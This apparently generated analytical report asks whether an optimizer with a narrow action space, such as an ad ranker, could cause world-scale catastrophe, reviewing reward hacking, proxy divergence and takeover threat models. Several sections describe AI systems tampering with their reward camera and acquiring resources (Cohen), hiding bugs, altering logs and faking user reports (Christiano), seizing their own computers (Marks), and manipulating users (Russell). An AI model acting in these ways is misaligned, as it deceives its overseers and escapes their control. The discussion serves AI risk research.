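# Can an Optimizer with a Narrow Range of Actions Cause a World-Scale Catastrophe?

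## What an action space is and how it can be narrow

A narrow optimizer is an AI system that picks actions to raise a score and can act in only one small way. Examples include a program that chooses which advertisement to show and one that places buy and sell orders on an exchange. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how much damage such a system could do. Some think a system that can only choose ads is limited to the damage ads can do, which is very little compared with the end of civilization. Others think small actions can influence something large, such as what billions of people pay attention to, so a system's range of actions is a poor guide to the size of its effects.

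An *optimizer's* *action space* is the set of things it can do at each decision. For example, the optimizer might be a program that fills the only ad slot on a web page. Each time someone opens the page, the program receives 1,000 candidate ads, predicts how likely the visitor is to click on each, and shows one. Its action space is those 1,000 ads. It can't lower a price or write to the visitor, and it can't leave the slot blank unless its designers add "no ad" as option 1,001. The interface sets this limit, however clever the program is. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) explains that the environment defines the possible actions, and that these can change from one situation to the next, as the legal moves in a board game do.

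The optimizer picks actions by a rule called its *policy*. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines a policy as a probability distribution over the action space in every state. For the ad ranker, the state is the information the program has about the visitor and the page. Its policy might put 95% of the probability on the ad with the highest predicted click rate and spread the rest over the other 999 to collect data on how they perform. Training changes the policy but not the action space. Picking one ad out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so about ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it.

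The figure of 1,000 is roughly realistic. Meta (2024), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes an ad system whose first stage cuts tens of millions of ads down to a few thousand, which larger models then rank. The toy ranker's single act is less realistic. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's automation suite also takes over decisions about audience, placement, budget and creative (the picture and wording of the ad). A deployed ad system therefore has a wider action space than the toy ranker, and its failures are only partial evidence about pure rankers.

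Nobody wants clicks for their own sake. The advertiser wants sales, and the visitor wants, if anything, to hear about things worth having. The click is a *proxy*: a measurable score that stands in for what people want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make this exact. Let R be the true reward, R̃ the proxy, and J(π, R) the expected reward, discounted over time, that a policy π earns under R. They start from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving, and call R̃ a proxy if it correlates with R over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing R̃ produces a policy π with

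J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

so that people would have done better with the base policy. For the ad ranker, the base policy might be to show relevant ads at random. Under that policy people mostly click on things they're glad to find, and the correlation holds. Training on clicks then shifts the policy toward whatever gets clicked, including the ads where the correlation fails.

*Proxy divergence* is a slightly looser notion, in which the proxy keeps rising or holds steady while what it stands for gets worse. It can begin well before the true reward drops below any baseline, and it is hard to rule out in advance. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They found that almost no proxy is unhackable when the system can follow any policy, so the remaining question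 is how much damage the divergence does.

Meta's ad business is a real example of clicks failing to match a person's interest. According to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in November 2025, in an article reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the company's platforms showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. A person who clicks on one scam ad will probably be shown others, also according to the documents, because the personalization system treats the click as a sign of interest. Meta's spokesman replied that the documents give a selective view and that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. The documents show a gap between the proxy and the target, but not that better click prediction widened it, which proxy divergence in the full sense would require.

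A measurable score and a narrow action space are separate properties, though discussions often confuse them. In his comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes that whether a system optimizes something easy to measure is "mostly orthogonal" to whether it is narrow or an agent. For example, a company with thousands of employees can act in many ways and still pursue an easily measured goal such as quarterly revenue, while a thermostat can do very little but may serve exactly the goal its owner has in mind.

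### Four things that "narrow" can mean

The plainest meaning of "narrow" is *few options*. The size of an action space is then the number of actions available at one decision, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. The ad ranker has 10 bits per choice and a light switch has one.

Options can also be *coarse*, which is a matter of the gaps between them. Two rankers may each have 1,000 ads, but if the first has 1,000 versions of one shoe ad and the second has ads from 1,000 industries, only the first can make fine adjustments. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied this directly. In a traffic simulation, an AI policy set the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers, and they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε. A large ε means coarse control. As they made ε smaller, the proxy reward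 stayed about level and the true reward fell. That is one simulated road network with one size of model, but it gives some reason to count coarseness separately. (Rounding also cuts the number of options, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two.)

The number of *decisions* is also separate from the action space. A ranker that runs once a year can have the same action space as one that runs a billion times a day. *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single central model that predicts clicks and conversions (purchases, sign-ups and the like) across all of Meta's ad surfaces. About 3.6 billion people use at least one of the company's apps each day, so even one ad choice per person would mean 3.6 billion decisions a day. The central model requires too much computation to run live, so smaller models use what it has learned to serve the ads. An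 error in the central model could therefore affect a great many choices at once.

The last meaning is small *reach*, where reach is the range of things in the world that a system's actions can change, directly or through people and other systems. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give a formula that captures a good part of it. Take a population U, and for each person u a data point z(u), such as monthly spending on advertised goods. Let F be the set of actions open to a firm, and z_f(u) what the data point would become if the firm took action f. Performative power is

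P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

the largest average change that any available action could bring about. (An "action" in their setting is a whole prediction rule that the firm puts into service, so a change of policy in the ad ranker would count as one action.) The formula ties reach to the list of options in one direction only. Adding an action to F can raise P or leave it where it was, and can never lower it. But a set F with two members can already have an enormous P, if one of the two moves everybody.

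Pan and colleagues' epidemic simulation shows how much the four can differ. A policy sets the severity of social distancing in a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. There are five stages of restrictions, and once a day the policy can move up a stage, move down a stage or keep the current one. These three coarse options amount to under 1.6 bits a day, or at most 317 bits over the 200 daily decisions in a run of their benchmark. The ad ranker's choices reach that total in 32 page views. Yet each distancing decision affects how the whole simulated population behaves.

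The table compares four systems. Apart from Meta's 3.6 billion users, its figures are assumptions, chosen to be of a plausible size.

| System | Options per decision | Grain of the options | Decisions per day | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine playing a million online games a day | About 35 legal moves (5 bits) | Very coarse: neighboring moves can win or lose the game | 40 million | The boards, and the people playing |
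| Ad ranker on a platform of Meta's size | 1,000 ads (10 bits) | Coarse: whole finished ads | 3.6 billion or more | The attention and spending of billions of people |
| Trading system in one large market | 20,000 orders: buy or sell, 100 prices, 100 sizes (14 bits) | Very fine: one price step, one unit | 100,000 | The prices at which everyone else in the market trades |
| Language model in one conversation, without tools | 100,000 tokens, or word pieces (17 bits) | Fine: near-synonyms are separate options | A few thousand | One reader, and whatever that reader does next |

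Each column ranks the systems in a different order. The language model has the most options and makes the fewest decisions. The chess engine, the favorite example of people who think narrow systems are safe, ranks last on options, grain and reach, but second on decisions. The ad ranker is third on options and grain, and first on reach and decisions. The order for reach also depends on the unit. The ad ranker comes first if reach is measured in people, but the trading system might if it is measured in dollars.

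The language model's row is the least stable because it changes completely once the model can run programs or send messages. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures the influence of such agents by their empowerment, the mutual information between what an agent does and the states that follow. This is roughly how many bits of the future the agent's choices determine. Empowerment is a better guide to influence than vocabulary size, but it treats all bits alike. Determining whether a lamp is on counts as one bit, and so does determining whether a city floods. Measuring reach therefore also requires something like Hardt and colleagues' distance, which measures how much changes.

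"Narrow" can also describe an AI's skills rather than its actions. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* uses the word this way when it warns about narrow AI, such as a model that is very capable in biology and that a malicious expert could use to develop a weapon. In that example, the expert takes the actions and has the full range of actions available to an expert.

### Two levels of harm

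*Large-scale harm* hurts millions of people or does billions of dollars of damage, but the world recovers from it. A *world-scale catastrophe* is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of human control from which the world does not recover.

The first threshold is not very high for a system with many users. If an ad ranker's policy led each of 3.6 billion people to waste two dollars a year, hardly anyone would notice, but the losses would total $7.2 billion a year. Adding up small losses in this way cannot reach the second threshold, which is defined by permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list three such endpoints (extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent disempowerment) and distinguish them from disasters that civilization survives with its capacity to recover. A financial collapse or a regional war would not meet that standard,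 nor would "an unprecedented global disaster" by itself. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, if people comfortably handed over one decision after another until they had no realistic way of taking them back.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) likewise sorts cases by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Its middle category, "bounded" loss of control, covers great damage that people can still contain at great cost, and is close to large-scale harm. Its top category is narrower than world-scale catastrophe because it excludes gradual disempowerment, which the paper treats as too uncertain to place. That omission would matter for narrow optimizers, since a slow loss of human control is one of the outcomes people fear from them.

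### The claim under test

The claim is that *a broad action space is necessary for proxy divergence to become a world-scale catastrophe.* An action space's breadth depends on how many options there are at each decision, how finely they differ, and whether they cover more than one small kind of act. It does not depend on how many decisions the optimizer makes or how far their effects reach. If "broad" meant wide reach, the claim would be trivially true, because anything that ruins the whole world must reach the whole world. An ad ranker that runs billions of times a day and reaches billions of people still has a narrow action space, so the claim implies that it could not cause a world-scale catastrophe by maximizing clicks.

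This report counts a language model as broad if it can write freely to people or to other software. Such a model only outputs tokens, but the tokens can form instructions that people and programs carry out. Calling it narrow would refute the claim that narrow optimizers can't cause a world-scale catastrophe, but only because we had chosen the token as the unit of action.

A single sound counterexample would refute the claim that an optimizer needs a broad action space to cause a world-scale catastrophe. History contains no such catastrophe, so the counterexample has to be an argument that traces a route from a narrow optimizer to a permanent endpoint and supports every step. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, it must explain, among other things, why the harm spreads, why attempts to stop it fail and why recovery fails afterward. The system must also stay within its original options throughout,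 since a ranker that breaks into other computers has acquired a broad action space. Finally, the system's pursuit of its proxy must cause the catastrophe. If a feed optimized for clicks drives two nuclear powers into a war they would otherwise have avoided, and nobody recovers from it, that counts against the claim even though generals gave the orders. A war that was coming anyway doesn't count, and neither does a freak accident in which one ad happens to reach one unstable officer, because any act can have consequences of that sort.

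Other findings would weaken the claim without refuting it. These include large-scale harm from a real narrow system, an experiment in which limiting a system's options doesn't reduce the damage, and a good argument for some of the steps leading to catastrophe but not the last. A catastrophe that needed thousands of different narrow systems acting at once would also only weaken the claim, since together they might have a broad action space that none of them has alone.

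Evidence that broad systems are dangerous has no bearing on the claim that a world-scale catastrophe requires a broad range of actions, because the claim is about whether breadth is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. The fact that narrow systems haven't caused such a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence for the claim, since broad systems haven't caused one either.

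## The view that a narrow optimizer can do only bounded harm

There are three main reasons to think that an optimizer with a narrow action space can do only limited harm. Its actions may have too little effect on the world, as a chess program's do. It may lack the competence to cause a catastrophe, if that takes general reasoning. Or its task may be so small in scope that a catastrophe would not improve its score. People often conflate these reasons, but they fail in different cases.

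### Reach: the chess engine

Chess programs have been stronger than the best humans for decades, yet none has hurt anyone by playing well. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that no human can now seriously compete with chess software running on an ordinary laptop.

The harm a narrow optimizer can do seems bounded because an optimizer changes the world only through its outputs. A chess engine outputs one of about 35 legal moves, which changes the position on a board. Making the engine stronger improves its choice of move but doesn't give it new moves to choose from, so a perfect engine would be as harmless as a mediocre one. In Hardt and colleagues' formula for performative power, P, let z(u) be a person's income or health and let each f be a different way of playing chess. Then P is about zero, however well the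 engine plays.

This view is right about a chess engine, but only because the engine is isolated from the world, not because it is narrow. If a power company connected the engine to its grid so that each of the 35 moves opened a different circuit breaker, the engine would still have only 35 options, but it could black out a city. An ad ranker is already connected to the world, because each ad it chooses is shown to a person, who may spend money or change their mind as a result.

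The engine's score is isolated too, because it depends only on the position and not on anything that happens to the opponent away from the board. If a chess website retrained its engine to keep people playing for as long as possible, the engine would have the same legal moves, but its score would now depend on how people behave. It might learn to lose just often enough to keep someone playing late into the night. The ad ranker is like this retrained engine, because a click is something a person does. So although the safety record of ordinary chess engines is good evidence that superhuman skill isn't dangerous by itself, it provides very little evidence about ad rankers.

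### Competence: extreme optimization takes general reasoning

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the argument from competence in the 2021 post on narrow, non-agentic AI that drew Christiano's comment about measurable goals. Ngo was responding to Christiano's scenario in which AI systems that pursue easily measured goals gradually replace people in deciding society's direction. In one example, law enforcement creates a false sense of security by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

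Ngo doubted that a narrow system could do this. To keep the true level of crime secret, it would have to stop surveys and studies from revealing it, probably for years, while people were trying to find out. He asked how anyone would get the data to train a system on, for example, whether a certain type of extortion leads to an arrest a few months later. More generally, he claimed that pushing a simple metric to an extreme, against creative human opposition, requires taking account of many things that nobody measures. He thought this would take reasoning about as powerful and general as a human's, so a system that could do it would no longer be narrow. He also thought such a system would be less likely to pursue a crude metric, because people can train a more general system to follow vaguer instructions.

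On this view, the ad ranker might raise clicks for a while by showing more scam ads, but then users complain, advertisers leave and regulators open investigations. A program that only predicts clicks can't respond to any of that. To protect its click rate, it would have to do something like choose ads that discredit the regulator, which would seem to require some idea of what a regulator is.

Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness, and that the systems in his scenario have a detailed understanding of the world. Ngo later added a note saying that he had apparently misread Christiano and no longer fully endorsed this part of the post. This does little to weaken Ngo's point about narrow systems, since Christiano wasn't defending the position Ngo attacked. If anything, it helps Ngo's point, because one of the best-known stories about measurable goals ruining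 the world is not about narrow optimizers and so can't be used as evidence against it.

Christiano and Ngo disagreed about training data. Christiano considered it an open question whether a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes would also predict well over 1,000, perhaps by applying a short-term prediction repeatedly. He also thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. If he's right, slow feedback is less of a barrier than Ngo supposed.

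*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) establishes conditions under which an AI system that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes provably leads to catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe. The paper attributes the danger to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence", and finds that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. But a system's capabilities can be limited by bad planning as well as by a narrow range of actions.

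Ngo's argument has the same gap. He uses "narrow" to describe a system's reasoning, but the claim under test is about a narrow range of actions. A system could reason as well as any human and still only be able to choose one of 1,000 ads. Ngo's argument doesn't rule out such a system causing a world-scale catastrophe, which would refute the claim that a broad action space is necessary. Companies may never use a general reasoner just to pick ads, but then the world would be safe because of how companies use their systems, and a broad action space still wouldn't be *necessary* for catastrophe.

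The argument also depends heavily on the optimizer facing "creative human opposition". When people don't notice a harm, or don't much mind it, the optimizer has nobody to outwit and doesn't need general reasoning. Ngo expected people to notice a disaster in the making and stop it, which is a claim about society rather than the optimizer. He also made an exception for manipulation, which he thought narrow systems might do very well. Companies can collect plenty of data on it, influencing one person doesn't depend much on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly, so the data stay useful. Online advertising fits this description. Ngo still expected AI-driven addiction to be a public health problem rather than a catastrophe, since many people avoid things they know are addictive. He therefore accepts that a narrow system could do large-scale harm, but relies on people's reactions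 to keep it from getting worse.

### Scope: short tasks and bounded services

The remaining argument concerns a system's purpose. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which advanced AI consists of many services, such as translation or engineering design, instead of one general agent with plans of its own. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded time and resources. It can be superhuman at the task without having any goal beyond it.

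Barak and Edelman make a related, more detailed case against the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems with their own goals overpower humanity. They call a goal long-term if it requires planning on the scale of taking over the world, across long periods and large numbers of people. Winning a chess game and choosing stocks to maximize next week's return are short-term goals by this standard. Driving a car and trading also count as short-term, so the category covers much more than programs that only give advice.

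They argue that loss of control requires that powerful AI systems with long-term goals exist and that, in several key domains, *only* such systems are powerful. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument but doubt the second. If short-term systems are nearly as useful, a rogue long-term planner would face humans equipped with excellent short-term AI for engineering, security and so on, and it probably wouldn't have a decisive advantage over them.

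They have two main reasons for thinking that short-term systems will remain competitive. One is that the world is too chaotic for long-term planning to give much advantage. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but does little better for a day several months away, and they expect the same of business and politics. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, an article in Understanding AI, similarly argues that large social systems may be too complex for any intelligence to understand and control perfectly. It is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who often use chess to illustrate how a superintelligence would defeat humanity.

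Their other reason comes from how reinforcement learning works. Suppose a system takes H actions before it receives a reward, and each action has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of getting through to a useful signal is then

(1 − p)^H,

which shrinks exponentially as H grows. If p is 1%, the chance is about 37% for 100 actions and about 0.004% for 1,000. Chess avoids the worst of this because a program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which nobody can do with a company or a country. This is a claim about how hard training is, so better training methods would weaken it.

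Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives for this reason, and they don't expect long-term goals to appear by themselves. GPT-3, an early language model, learned to predict the next token of human text. When generating a long passage, it could in principle make its own output easy to predict by repeating "blah". The first few repetitions would score badly, but after about ten, the next "blah" would be nearly certain. GPT-3 doesn't do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately, not the total over a passage. By the same reasoning, an ad ranker trained on individual clicks wouldn't give up clicks today to make its users easier to predict next year.

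If all this is right, short-term systems won't *try* to take over the world, but they might still do great harm. Barak and Edelman write that there can be many risks even from short-term AI. They discuss proxies in a footnote, where they accept that a system trained on a short-term evaluation may "overoptimize" the measure, as in Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They treat this as an engineering problem that regularization, which penalizes a system for extreme solutions, can probably fix, but they offer no argument that the damage would be limited if nobody fixed it. Drexler's bounds have the same limitation. An ad ranker can finish its task in a fraction of a second on a fixed amount of computing power, but neither bound limits what people do after they see the ad.

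Chaos doesn't limit the damage either. It makes a complex system hard to control, but people damage systems they can't control all the time.

#### Christiano's reply

In the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay, Paul Christiano agreed with much of it, including that AI will probably have its biggest advantage in short-term, well-scoped decisions. He thought that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could "significantly (though not indefinitely) postpone" the point at which misaligned AI becomes fatal. By narrow systems he meant systems that have scoped, short-term goals but might still be extremely competent.

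To explain why the delay might end, Christiano described an AI that writes software for a business. The business could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI for its reasons, but it would probably get better code if it ran the software, monitored it and looked at what users said in the first hour. This rewards good code, but also code that hides problems, alters logs or fakes user reports. Suppose someone discovers the tampering months later and retrains the AI to avoid it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people will eventually catch. In the second case, the business has inadvertently given the AI a goal that depends on what happens months later. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

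In his replies on the forum LessWrong (*All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*), Edelman objected that businesses would have to ignore a danger that people had already pointed out to them, and that some of the tampering would surely come to light and cause alarm. The essay expressed hope that developers could extract safe short-term components from a system with long-term goals, but Edelman conceded that this is more likely than not to be extremely hard.

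The researcher Sam Marks raised another objection on the same page. He imagined an AI that writes business plans and whose only goal is to make the number at a certain memory address small before its current session ends. It has no long-term goals, so it doesn't plot against anyone. But if its ordinary work gives it resources and power, it may one day be able to seize the computers it runs on and change the number directly. It could then do something catastrophic that it hadn't planned in advance.

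Both examples weaken the idea that short-term goals are enough for safety, but they don't refute the claim about action spaces, because neither AI has a narrow one. Christiano's AI writes software, and Marks explicitly assumes that his can do more than output text, for example by searching the internet and contacting human experts. An ad ranker, by contrast, can't alter a log or seize a computer.

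A milder version of Christiano's problem does fit an ad ranker. Suppose a platform removes every ad that draws complaints within 30 days and trains its ranker on the rest. The remaining ads will include good ones, but also some whose harm appears after day 30, such as ads for an investment scheme that takes a year to collapse. This can happen even if the ranker has no long-term goal and no understanding of fraud. The harm could be large-scale, since many people may buy into such schemes before anyone complains, but turning it into a world-scale catastrophe would take several further steps.

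### Breadth as a premise in arguments for catastrophe

Some of the best-known arguments that AI could destroy humanity assume a system with broad abilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that give real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems must also make plans based on a model of the world and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The report estimates about a 5% chance that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An ad ranker may be good at one form of persuasion, but it has no such understanding of power.

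*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) is even more explicit about actions. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, because the two numbers have always been the same so far.

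A capable agent would want to know which explanation is right, and it could find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It would learn that its reward depends on the number the camera sees. The best way to get the maximum reward is then to make sure that the camera always sees a 1 and that nobody ever interferes. The agent can always make its control of the camera a little more secure, for example by cutting the chance of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million. It therefore keeps acquiring resources, including the energy that people need to grow food.

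The argument rests on six assumptions. The table applies them to a chess engine and to the ad ranker with 1,000 ads.

| Assumption | Chess engine | Ad ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human | Fails: it already has the rules of the game | Fails for a ranker that only predicts clicks |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Holds at most within the game | Partly holds: it shows some ads just to see how they perform |
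| 3. It has no overwhelming bias toward the explanation of its reward that people intended | Fails: "winning brings reward" is by far the simplest explanation | Holds: its score is the recorded click from the start |
| 4. It can test the competing explanations cheaply | Fails: chess moves make poor experiments | Fails if it plans only for the next click |
| 5. Its action space is rich enough for a takeover to be possible | Fails | Fails, unless ads can get people to do the rest |
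| 6. It will beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | Irrelevant: there is no way to win | Irrelevant if assumption 5 fails |

Cohen himself exempts the chess player, because he thinks assumption 3 fails for it. An agent that has only ever seen chess positions would need a much more complicated picture of the world to suspect that it's on Earth, inside a computer that someone could tamper with. When he and his host discuss how the agent could test that suspicion, the host notes that it has only about 20 moves to choose from, and Cohen says it would be tricky to send a message to the people watching by moving pawns.

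The ad ranker is less reliably safe. Its designers already score it on recorded clicks and not on whether people wanted the ad, so it doesn't have to discover that the two differ. It can also experiment easily, because it makes billions of choices a day. Assumption 4 fails only because a ranker that optimizes for the next click gains nothing from an experiment whose benefit comes later. Cohen makes this point about short-sighted agents in general. If engineers gave the ranker a longer horizon and a much better model of the world, assumptions 1, 2 and 4 might all hold, even though it would still be choosing from the same 1,000 ads.

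That would leave assumption 5, which is about the action space. Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent with "a rich enough action space" can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Other arguments for catastrophe also depend on the agent getting around the limits on its actions. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) includes the condition that an agent can bypass restrictions "by acting through proxy agents", meaning other agents that act for it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent must gain enough power to carry out a takeover before it can safely tamper with its own reward.

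A catastrophe might not require a rich action space. Cohen and colleagues' assumptions are meant to be enough for a catastrophe together. If one of them fails, their argument no longer holds, but a catastrophe could still happen in some other way. Their argument is also specifically about takeover. In the interview, Cohen says that an agent that does anything bad-looking without taking over the world would simply get shut off. This is reassuring about a ranker that tries to seize power and fails, but less so about one whose effects build up slowly and never look bad enough for anyone to shut it off.

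It's also unclear how rich the range of actions has to be. An AI that only plays chess can communicate almost nothing to people through its moves, while one that can write to them freely can ask them to do almost anything. Cohen imagines two rival AIs that affect the world mainly by showing people text and getting them to act on it. An ad ranker falls somewhere between these cases. It can't write anything, but it chooses from 1,000 ads that people wrote to change what readers do.

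## The view that narrow actions can move whole societies

An ad ranker or a news feed only picks items from a list. People who think such a system could do enormous harm point out that the people who see those items vote, spend money and run governments. The system's small choices might therefore have large effects through what those people do.

### Russell: a feed gains from predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), applies this idea to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. He considers them not very intelligent, but thinks they can affect the whole world because they directly influence billions of people. Companies typically design them to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell thinks changing people so that they become more predictable achieves this better than showing them what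 they already like to click on. He believes that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so an algorithm can raise click-through by making its users more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences, although he grants that the code "had a helping hand from some humans".

A toy example shows how a feed can get more clicks by making a user more predictable. Suppose the feed has left-wing and right-wing articles, and a user clicks only on those that match their mood. A moderate is in a left-wing mood half the time, so the feed gets clicks on 50% of its articles whatever it shows. A partisan is in the same mood 90% of the time, so the feed can get clicks on 90% by showing articles that match that mood. Suppose also that turning the moderate into a partisan takes 20 articles that get clicks only 30%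 of the time. The feed loses 20 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 4 clicks on those articles, then gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 clicks on each later one. It makes up the loss after ten more articles and is 28 clicks ahead after 100 articles in total.

Each step of Russell's argument needs a premise, and each premise could fail.

| Step | Premise it needs | How the premise could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The feed tries to get more clicks | The company scores it on clicks or something close to them | The company also scores it on what users say they value |
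| Predictable users click more | They are predictable in what they *do* click on | Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable |
| The feed can make users more predictable | The choice of items changes what people want | People's tastes are stubborn, or friends and other media matter more |
| The feed learns to do this | Its training gives it credit for clicks that come much later | It learns only from the next click |
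| It makes users politically extreme | Extremists are the most predictable users it can produce | Football fans are just as predictable and easier to produce |
| Whole societies suffer | The changes add up across users, and institutions can't absorb them | The changes cancel out or are too small |

The premise about later clicks is especially doubtful. Russell writes that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind "like any rational entity", but a feed that counts only the next click would never give up four clicks now to gain 32 later. Barak and Edelman made the same point about GPT-3. Russell makes the time horizon explicit in a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he writes that the algorithms manipulate people "in pursuit of their long-term objective". Experiments are needed to find out whether real recommenders learn to do this. His conclusion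 could be true even without this premise, if the articles that get the most clicks today also happen to make people more extreme.

The later paper is also more cautious about the consequences. The book lists the resurgence of fascism as a result, while the paper proposes only that the effect "may be contributing to growing polarization and extremism".

The basic incentive also exists outside politics. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* considers any software agent that controls a person's access to content, or some other part of their experience, and whose reward depends on what the person does. Such an agent benefits from steering the person's behavior, whether it manages a feed, an online shop or ad rankings.

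Ngo expected narrow systems to do limited damage because many people avoid things they know to be addictive. That defense works less well against the change Russell describes. People who can't stop scrolling may notice that something is wrong, but people who have become more partisan usually think they have come to understand politics better. They have no reason to resist the feed, so it can influence them without being smarter than they are.

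The feed's options can also get worse without any change to its interface. If angry articles get more clicks, publishers will write more of them, and next year the feed will have angrier articles to choose from. It still only chooses which articles to show, so it still counts as a narrow optimizer.

Even if all of Russell's premises are true, the harm he describes is large-scale but not world-scale. Europe could recover from the end of the EU and NATO. Russell offers feeds only as a hint of the real danger, and asks readers to imagine what "a really intelligent algorithm" could do. But a more intelligent feed would still choose from the same articles. It would find more effective sequences, up to the limit of what any sequence of articles can do to people, and nobody knows where that limit is. Russell's argument gives a reason to think that the limit for feeds is well above zero, which is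 the limit for a chess engine.

### Christiano: millions of optimizers with measurable goals

The scenario that Ngo criticized comes from the first part of Paul Christiano's post *What failure looks like* (2019). The post starts by arguing that trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. But someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants has no quick way to score each attempt, so they need to understand what they're doing. Similarly, it's easier to improve people's reported life satisfaction than to help them live good lives. Christiano expects machine learning to increase the advantage that easily measured goals already have, because it lets people search through a huge number of strategies.

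People will try to use optimization for good by building proxies for what they care about. These work at first. For example, a company pursuing profit mostly has to make things people want. As optimization gets stronger, more of the profit comes from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors may try to use their wealth to change the world, but they end up surrounded by advisers who only make them think they've had an impact.

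For a while, people notice these problems and fix them with better proxies and new restrictions. Eventually society becomes too complex for anyone to work out the fixes by reasoning, so people also leave the fixes to trial and error, which again selects for something measurable. By the end, any large attempt at reform has to contend with "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

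There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Humans permanently lose any real ability to influence where society is heading, which makes this a world-scale catastrophe.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people couldn't simply go back if they had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". They would have no other way to get the work done, and they would have created a collective system much more powerful than themselves, which could stop them from undoing the change. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, would oppose going back.

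Readers disagree about what kind of AI the story involves. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* takes it to be about special-purpose AI that becomes more powerful. Sam Clarke's short summary describes agentic systems that become more intelligent and general, and a commenter on the forum LessWrong stressed that these systems are neither narrow nor lacking in agency. Christiano's reply to Ngo supports Clarke's reading. The story could still matter for narrow optimizers if it would work equally well with only narrow optimizers in it.

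If separate narrow optimizers choose ads, prices, news items and loan approvals, the early part of the story still holds. A pricing program can raise profits by exploiting customers' confusion, and a lending program can favor borrowers who will pay the most late fees. But some of Christiano's examples no longer apply, because a program that only sets prices can't capture a regulator or flatter an investor.

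The later part of the story is harder to reconstruct. A pricing program can't resist reform, so the resistance would have to come from people, such as shareholders who profit from the program and customers who depend on it. Companies do lobby against rules that would cost them money, but they also change their own systems. For example, YouTube's recommender originally maximized clicks, and YouTube has since modified it to learn from human feedback.

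The researcher Carl Shulman raised a related objection in the comments on Christiano's post, saying that the halfway stage would be unstable. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to make better-aligned AI and to reverse things like Facebook's click-maximizing manipulation. If they have already lost the power to reverse such things, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano agreed that an AI takeover would follow soon afterward, perhaps in about a year. He conceded that the first part of his post is misleading in that sense, because it describes the last period in which people could still have prevented the disaster. He also said his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

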